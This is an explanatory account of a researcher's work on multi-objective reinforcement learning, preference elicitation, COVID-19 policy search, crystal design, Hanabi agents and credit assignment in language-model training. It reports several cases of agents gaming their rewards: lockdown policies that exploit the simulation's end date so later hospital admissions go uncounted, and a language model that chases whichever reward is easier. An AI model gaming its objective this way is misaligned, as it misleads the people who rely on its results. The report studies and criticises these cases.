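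Roijers and colleagues first tested GUTS on a five-armed bandit, with the product of the two objectives as the utility. The best arm averaged (0.4, 0.4), which lies below the line between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), so no weighted sum would select it. An earlier algorithm that assumed a weighted sum lost utility at a steady rate. GUTS settled on the best arm, with almost as little regret as an agent that knew the utility function from the start.

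A real user won't answer a question at every pull, so they also made GUTS wait between questions. The next table shows the effect after 500 pulls with 20 arms and two objectives.

| Pulls to wait after a question | Regret above an agent that knows the utility function | Questions, compared with no waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

With a wait of 20 pulls, the user gets at most 23 questions from GUTS in 500 pulls. Without any waiting, the user got no more than about 50, if the percentages in the last column cover the same 500 pulls. That is a lot for a busy official, but not for someone who uses a product every day. GUTS tolerated errors in the user's judgement of up to about 10% of the best arm's utility. At 20%, a run of wrong answers sometimes led it to choose a worse arm. The gap between GUTS and the fully informed agent also grew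 with four and six objectives.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) set a different task in their later study, presented at AAMAS. The agent gets a fixed number of pulls and a fixed number of questions, and only its final recommendation counts. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent uses a given number of questions, not how few it needs.

This study again uses weighted sums. With two objectives, the algorithm starts with 100 evenly spaced, equally likely candidate weightings. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of the candidates consistent with that answer by 0.95 and that of the others by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user prefers (6, 3) to (3, 6), which implies a weight above 0.5 on the first objective, and then prefers (6, 3) to (7, 0), which implies a weight below 0.75. The probability that the weight lies between 0.5 and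 0.75 rises from 25% to about 86%. The algorithm keeps the other candidates because the user's answers may be mistaken.

To choose a question, the algorithm draws a weighting and a reward vector for each arm from its beliefs, then shows the user the two highest-scoring vectors. Deciding when to ask is harder. Early on, the agent has little data on the arms, so its questions involve made-up outcomes. If it waits too long, it will already have used its pulls on arms the user would never want.

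At each step, the study's new algorithm, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), can either pull an arm or ask the user a question. To choose, it runs thousands of simulations. In each one, it draws a set of arms and a user from its current beliefs, tries an action, plays out the remaining pulls and questions, and scores the result. It then takes the action with the highest average score. One possible score is whether the final recommendation was the best arm in the simulated problem. A more effective score is the agent's certainty at the end of the simulation. MCBUL estimates this by drawing repeatedly from the agent's final beliefs and counting how often the same arm is best.

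Reymond and colleagues compared MCBUL with fixed schedules. The figures are the percentages of runs that found the best arm, first on 10,000 random bandits and then on the 30 they used to test MCBUL.

| When the agent asks | 10,000 bandits | 30 bandits |
|---|---|---|
| After pulling every arm equally often | 66.96% | – |
| After all the pulls | 67.80% | – |
| Before all the pulls | 72.70% | – |
| At regular intervals | 75.07% | 74.48% |
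| When MCBUL chooses | – | 78.38% |
| Never, because it knows the utility function | 83.29% | 85.26% |

Asking all the questions at the end was barely better than pulling the arms in rotation. This counts against the common practice of learning first and consulting the user afterwards, at least when pulls are scarce. MCBUL closed 36% of the gap between regular questions and full knowledge, and it did better than regular questions on all 30 bandits. It needed 100,000 simulations per decision to do this, with 1,000 draws to score each one. That much computation makes sense only if a pull or a question is expensive, as in a clinical trial.

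MCBUL has trouble with many arms or objectives because the numbers of search-tree branches and candidate weightings grow too fast. It also can't learn preferences as flexible as those GUTS could, although Reymond and colleagues suggest using Gaussian processes in MCBUL too. Both studies simulated the user with a mathematical function and random error, but real people may get tired, learn from the questions or change their minds. A bandit has no sequence of states, so the experiments don't show how well the timing of questions would work for an agent that runs a reservoir through a season.

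### Unknown preferences and Belgium's first wave

An epidemic affects a whole country, and no official could give one utility function that everyone accepts. In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022), Reymond, Hayes and colleagues therefore used PCN to find a range of strategies for leaving Belgium's first lockdown. The team included the epidemiologists and biostatisticians Lander Willem, Steven Abrams and Niel Hens. The study appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2024.

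The simulator is a model that Abrams and others had built to inform Belgian policy makers and fitted to hospital admissions and blood tests for antibodies. It divides the population into ten age groups and tracks how many people in each are susceptible, exposed, infectious, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The rate at which people in age group k become infected is the sum of q C(k, k′) I(k′) over all age groups k′. C(k, k′) is the frequency of contacts between the two groups, I(k′) is the number of infectious people in group k′, and q converts contacts into infections. The full model uses different contact rates for people with and without symptoms.

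Each week the agent chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, which are the shares of work, school and leisure contacts that may continue. The resulting contact matrix is

Ĉ = C_home + p_w (C_work + C_transport) + p_s C_school + p_l (C_leisure + C_other).

Contacts at home never change, and compliance with a new rule builds up gradually. The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and imposes the lockdown from 14 March by fixing the three shares at 0.2, 0 and 0.1. PCN makes weekly decisions from 4 May, when the real lockdown ended, until 31 August. Schools are closed in July and August regardless of these decisions.

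One objective is to minimise hospital admissions or, in a second version, infections. The other is to minimise the contacts that uninfected people lose, as a stand-in for the burden on society. This measure is crude because it counts a lost hour with a teacher the same as a lost evening in a bar if both involve the same number of contacts. It also leaves out contacts between recovered and susceptible people.

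The original PCN scores each action on a list, which doesn't work when an action is three continuous numbers. Reymond and colleagues made the network output the three numbers directly and trained it to minimise their mean squared difference from the numbers used in past episodes. During training they added random noise to the actions for exploration. With a squared-error loss, however, the network averages past actions that differ. If two past episodes achieved the same return from the same situation, one by allowing 20% of leisure contacts and the other 80%, the network learns to allow 50%, which may not achieve that return.

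They ran a deterministic version of the model and a random one, in which chance affects how many people fall ill. For comparison, they used 100 policies that each keep one level of restriction throughout. The table scores the policies on hospital admissions and lost contacts, using the best outcomes from all runs in place of the true front.

| Policies | Hypervolume | ε | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
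| PCN trained on admissions, deterministic | 0.679 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| PCN trained on admissions, random | 0.674 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| PCN trained on infections, deterministic | 0.668 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| PCN trained on infections, random | 0.659 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 100 constant policies | 0.600 | 0.106 | 0.058 |

PCN found more than 100 policies, and these dominated the constant policies almost everywhere. The gains were largest in the middle of the front, where some of PCN's policies avoided more than 20,000 hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. They did this by changing the restrictions at the right time. A typical compromise policy reopened gradually over the school holidays, so that admissions stayed level and then declined. Many of the stricter policies prolonged the lockdown and differed mainly in when and how fast they lifted it. Even the strictest began to allow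 more work and leisure contacts from the end of July, when the epidemic had mostly died out. When the policy focused only on admissions, each person lost more than a thousand contacts over the four months, or about eight a day.

Constant restrictions are a weak baseline, however, because Belgium left lockdown in several phases. In a summary of the journal article, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2024) nevertheless describe them as the fixed policies generally used in practice. The comparison shows that restrictions work better when they change over time, as Belgium's already did, but not that PCN would have done better than the government's plan.

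Some of the policies also exploited the end of the simulation on 31 August. They lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, and most of the resulting rise in admissions came after that date, so it was not counted. On the front, these policies look as good as others that kept the epidemic under control. The difference is visible in the infection totals, because infections rise before admissions do. Reymond and colleagues conclude that experts need to interpret the results carefully. In practice, that means looking at each policy's weekly curves as well as its position on the front.

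The random version also shows the problem of luck that Paster and colleagues describe. PCN keeps its best episodes, some of which were good only by chance. Measured by infections, the fronts learned in the random model seemed to beat those from the deterministic one, which Reymond and colleagues attribute to lucky episodes. When they ran the policies again, the results fell short of the requested outcome by an average equivalent to about 1,059 extra admissions in the deterministic model and 3,633 in the random one. (The preprint reverses these figures, but only this order fits its normalised losses.) The effect is modest because chance changes the simulated epidemic little from week to week.

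Reymond and colleagues set the disease parameters to their average estimates, so they trained every policy on one version of the virus. If the virus had spread faster than estimated, a policy timed to reopen just as the epidemic faded could have set off a new wave. A government could check for this by running each policy under many plausible parameter values before considering it.

Even with a perfect simulator, the government would have to decide how many lost contacts are worth one hospital admission avoided. A front of more than 100 policies shows that trade-off, but few officials would read through them all. Comparison questions could help here too. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) use them to guide a decision maker through a Pareto set. They estimate the utility function from the answers and choose each new question to lead towards better options.

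## Research at Mila on materials, games and language models

Reymond mostly moved away from multi-objective learning at Mila, apart from IPRO, which he helped finish there. The Chandar Lab lists six papers from his time there. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has supervised it. Reymond is joint first author of one paper, about training language models to reason. He is second author of CrystalGym, a test environment for designing materials, third author of three papers, and sixth of ten authors on a paper about language-model agents. Chandar is last author of all six except the paper on language-model agents.

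### Designing crystals with a slow reward

Density functional theory (DFT) is a quantum-mechanical simulation that predicts a material's properties from its atoms. Because it is slow, most AI systems that propose new materials do not learn from it directly. Researchers often rely on faster learned predictors, which can be badly wrong. In *CrystalGym*, Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues (2025) cite two generative models whose crystals were stable 50% of the time according to a leading predictor but only 11% of the time according to DFT. CrystalGym instead lets an RL agent learn from DFT results as it trains. Govindarajan and colleagues first presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop on materials design.

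The agent starts with an empty crystal whose shape and atom positions are fixed. At each step it chooses a chemical element for the next position. To build SrLiH₃, one of the compositions the trained agents produced, it places one strontium, one lithium and three hydrogen atoms. The agent gets no reward until the crystal is full. DFT then calculates the property of interest, and the reward depends on how close the result is to a target. Govindarajan had proposed this step-by-step formulation in an earlier paper, where the agent learned from stored data.

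The benchmark uses seven cubic crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. Each crystal has four to eight atoms in its repeating unit. The agent chooses from either 18 elements, none of them transition metals, or 30, including iron and cobalt. Filling eight positions from 18 elements allows about 11 billion combinations. At 20 seconds per calculation, testing them one after another would take about 7,000 years.

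| Property | Easier target | Harder target | Best reward | Reward if DFT fails | Time per calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 300 GPa | 500 GPa | 0 | −5 | about 130 s | at most 0.1% |
| Density | 3 g/cm³ | 5 g/cm³ | 1 | −1 | about 20 s | at most 0.01% |
| Band gap (energy an electron needs to start conducting) | 1.12 eV | 2 eV | 1 | −1 | about 20 s | over 20% |

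Govindarajan and colleagues tested four standard algorithms, training each with five random seeds in every setting. PPO improves its policy in small steps using fresh experience. DQN estimates the value of each action and reuses stored experience, and Rainbow adds several improvements to DQN. SAC also reuses experience and encourages the agent to vary its choices.

In the simplest setting, the agent trained on one crystal with the easier targets and 18 elements. PPO quickly found good or fairly good solutions for density and bulk modulus. DQN and Rainbow improved steadily on all three properties, though they reached high rewards for band gap on only some crystals. SAC did not learn in this or any other setting, even after tuning. The algorithm itself may be the cause, since other researchers have found that the original SAC does poorly when actions are discrete.

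### Why PPO settled for a zero band gap

On band gap, PPO learned to avoid failed calculations and then kept building crystals with no gap at all, even though it had come across better ones during training. The reward for a gap p and a target t is exp(−(p − t)²), which gives these values:

| Result of the calculation | Reward, target 1.12 eV | Reward, target 2 eV |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | −1 | −1 |
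| 0 eV | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 eV | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1.12 eV | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 eV | 0.46 | 1 |

With a target of 1.12 eV, a zero-gap crystal gets a reward of exp(−1.12²), or about 0.29, at no risk. If a riskier policy fails 20% of the time and otherwise either hits the target exactly or produces a zero gap, it has to hit the target 36% of the time to match the safe policy's average reward. An algorithm that learns only from recent experience can easily settle on the safe policy before reaching that rate. DQN and Rainbow store past experience, so they can keep learning from their rare successes.

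The safe reward is only part of the explanation. A zero gap earns almost no reward when the target is 2 eV, yet this target was at least as hard for the agents. They rarely encountered a gap above 1.5 eV, partly because DFT tends to underestimate band gaps. Because of the same bias, a crystal that reaches the 1.12 eV target in simulation probably has a larger gap in reality.

### The full benchmark

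The main benchmark that Govindarajan and colleagues propose combines the harder targets with several crystals and 18 elements. The agent trains on five crystals and then has to fill the two it hasn't seen. PPO, DQN and Rainbow all reached the target density, but none did well on bulk modulus or band gap. Only a few runs, on a few crystals, produced a band gap above zero, and many of the calculations failed.

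Even the success on density is modest. Govindarajan and colleagues label 5 g/cm³ an out-of-distribution target, but it lies well within the normal range for cubic crystals in their own data. When they set PPO a target of 8 g/cm³ in the single-crystal setting, it failed on all seven crystals. They treat density mainly as a check that the set-up works.

They also tried a language model, LLaMA-3 8B, as the agent. They first trained it on about 20,000 known crystals, then used REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, to improve its choices. On a single crystal, it came fairly close to the target density within a few hundred episodes. On five crystals together, it showed no sign of learning after 10,000 episodes, even with the easier density target, which DQN and Rainbow could handle with much smaller networks. The training updated the model after every episode, which makes learning very noisy, so this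 result doesn't show that language models are unsuited to the task.

More than 60% of the 3,200 compositions the team looked up were missing from the Materials Project. But many of the generated crystals had positive formation energies, which means they are less stable than their separate elements. DFT can also move the atoms into lower-energy positions, but the team skipped this step because it takes too long. They therefore do not claim that anyone could make these materials.

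A useful material must be stable and have the right properties, so finding one is a multi-objective problem. CrystalGym optimises one property at a time, and Govindarajan and colleagues name multi-objective RL as future work. Reymond's earlier methods would be an obvious place to start. CrystalGym's networks already take the target value as an input, much as PCN takes a desired return, although each experiment uses only one target per property. Placing an atom has a predictable result, which suits PCN. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because PCN learns from many episodes and each one would need a DFT calculation for every property.

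### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in order, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players can spend one of eight shared tokens to give a clue about another player's hand, and three wrong plays end the game. An agent trained by *self-play*, which means playing with copies of itself, often develops private conventions. It might learn that a clue about blue cards means "discard your oldest card", which is useless with a partner who doesn't know that convention.

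*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) presents R3D2, an agent that avoids much of this problem while still training by self-play. Sudhakar and Nekoei are joint first authors, and Reymond is third of six. Earlier agents read the state of the game as a long string of bits, whose layout changes with the number of players. R3D2 reads a text description instead, so an extra player only adds some text. It also reads each possible action as text, such as "reveal blue 2". Small language models turn the situation and the action into two lists of numbers, which R3D2 combines to score the action. Since it scores each action separately, the number of actions can vary.

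In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with separately trained copies as with itself, which Sudhakar and colleagues describe as a first for a self-play Hanabi agent. With three to five players the scores fell, but agents trained for one number of players still averaged more than 15 points with separately trained copies. Conventional agents scored slightly higher than R3D2 with their training partners but much lower with unfamiliar ones. Giving a conventional agent the text description but keeping its fixed list of actions helped only partly, so both changes matter. A version of R3D2 trained on all the player numbers at once was competitive in each, with no more training than the specialised versions.

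In a Bluesky post about the result on 6 April 2025, Reymond acknowledged that self-play can produce brittle strategies, but wrote that with the right representation and network architecture, "self-play can learn generalizable cooperative policies". He credited Sudhakar and Nekoei with leading the work. The experiments support his claim in the settings they tested, but all the unfamiliar partners were programs, and playing with people would be a harder test of cooperation. The tests with partners from other algorithms covered only two-player games, and those algorithms were all built on the same base as R3D2.

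Sudhakar and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models by having them play from the text descriptions. GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game and scored 0, while o3-mini averaged 12 points with a detailed prompt. Both models are now far behind the best, so these scores don't indicate what current models can do.

### Credit for each token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In RL training for mathematics, a model usually receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, though its full response may be hundreds of tokens long. The training algorithm has to determine how much credit to give each token.

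GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. PPO can assign credit more finely, but it needs a critic, which uses a lot of memory and is hard to train on such sparse rewards.

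Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, propose a way to spread credit over earlier tokens without a critic. Reymond shares first authorship with Prasanna Parthasarathi of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. The method adapts *eligibility traces*, an older RL technique in which each update also reaches back to earlier actions. If δₜ is the advantage at token t, the update is

Σₜ δₜ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ ∇log π(aₜ₋ₗ | sₜ₋ₗ),

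where the inner sum runs back from the current token to the first, and ∇log π is the direction that makes a token more likely. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, the token 100 places back gets 37% of the current token's weight. With λ = 0, the method reduces to GRPO.

δₜ comes from comparing whole answers, so it is the same for every token. The weights depend only on a token's position and don't reflect where the reasoning went wrong. In a 500-token answer, the first token's total weight is about 99 times the last token's, before the algorithm limits the size of the update. A simpler variant that multiplies each token's loss by a factor that grows towards the end of the answer performed about as well, so it is doubtful that the gains come mainly from crediting the right tokens. The accumulated terms also make the updates larger than GRPO's, which could account for some of the improvement.

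Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models, each on four sets of mathematics problems, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy across all training sets and benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 33.4% | 34.6% | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33.5% | 36.3% | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA 3B | 14.2% | 20.0% | 5.8 |
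| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.9% | 45.1% | 2.2 |

The average gain is 3 points. The abstract reports a gain of 4.5 points for the 7B model, but that figure comes from one training set, and the average over all four is about half as large. The same favourable comparison includes a 10-point gain on AIME24, which has 30 competition problems, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers.

GRPO-λ also made training less stable than GRPO did, and the trained models moved further from their starting points. Parthasarathi and colleagues capped negative advantages at −0.1 to limit the damage from wrong answers. They tested the method only on mathematics and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so its value for coding or much larger models is unknown.

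One problem they met recalls Reymond's earlier work. They first rewarded a model for both correct answers and proper formatting, but after long training it concentrated on whichever reward was easier to get. They solved this by teaching the format beforehand and rewarding only correctness. This practical fix removed one of the objectives, which is not possible when the user needs a trade-off between them.

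### Papers from 2026

Reymond is third author of three papers from the group in 2026. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, published at ICML, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from each observation once and then discard it, as a small device with little memory might have to. They train the agent to predict its own future internal representations so that it learns more from each observation. The method beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games while running on a few processor cores. *CoPeP* (2026), by Patil, Malviya, Reymond and colleagues, is a benchmark for updating protein language models as databases grow, with a decade of protein data and 31 tasks. According to Mila's abstract, using information about when sequences entered or left the database improved the models' predictions by up to 7%, even compared with training on all the data at once.

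The third paper, the NeurIPS one on Mila's list, is about exploration when rewards are rare. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) cites the workshop version as *Addressing sparse-rewards in RL with scalable hierarchical novel eigen options*, with Priyesh Vijayan as first author and Reymond third of six. The paper builds on a method from Theophilou and Simsek's *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality* (2025), which uses a map of how states connect to guide an agent from familiar states to rarely visited ones. The original method needed exact calculations that are impractical for games played from pixels. The new method learns an approximate map and adds a bonus for novelty. It scored about 1.8 times as much as two related methods in the game Montezuma's Revenge, and 1,135 in Venture, where the other two scored near zero.

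Reymond had a smaller part in the drug discovery project MMAI Gym for Science, as tenth of twenty authors. Insilico Medicine describes it as joint work with Liquid AI, a company that develops compact language models. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that their model outperformed larger ones in most settings and came close to specialist systems on tasks such as improving molecules and planning their synthesis. The Chandar Lab does not list the paper among Reymond's publications, which fits his Insilico affiliation.
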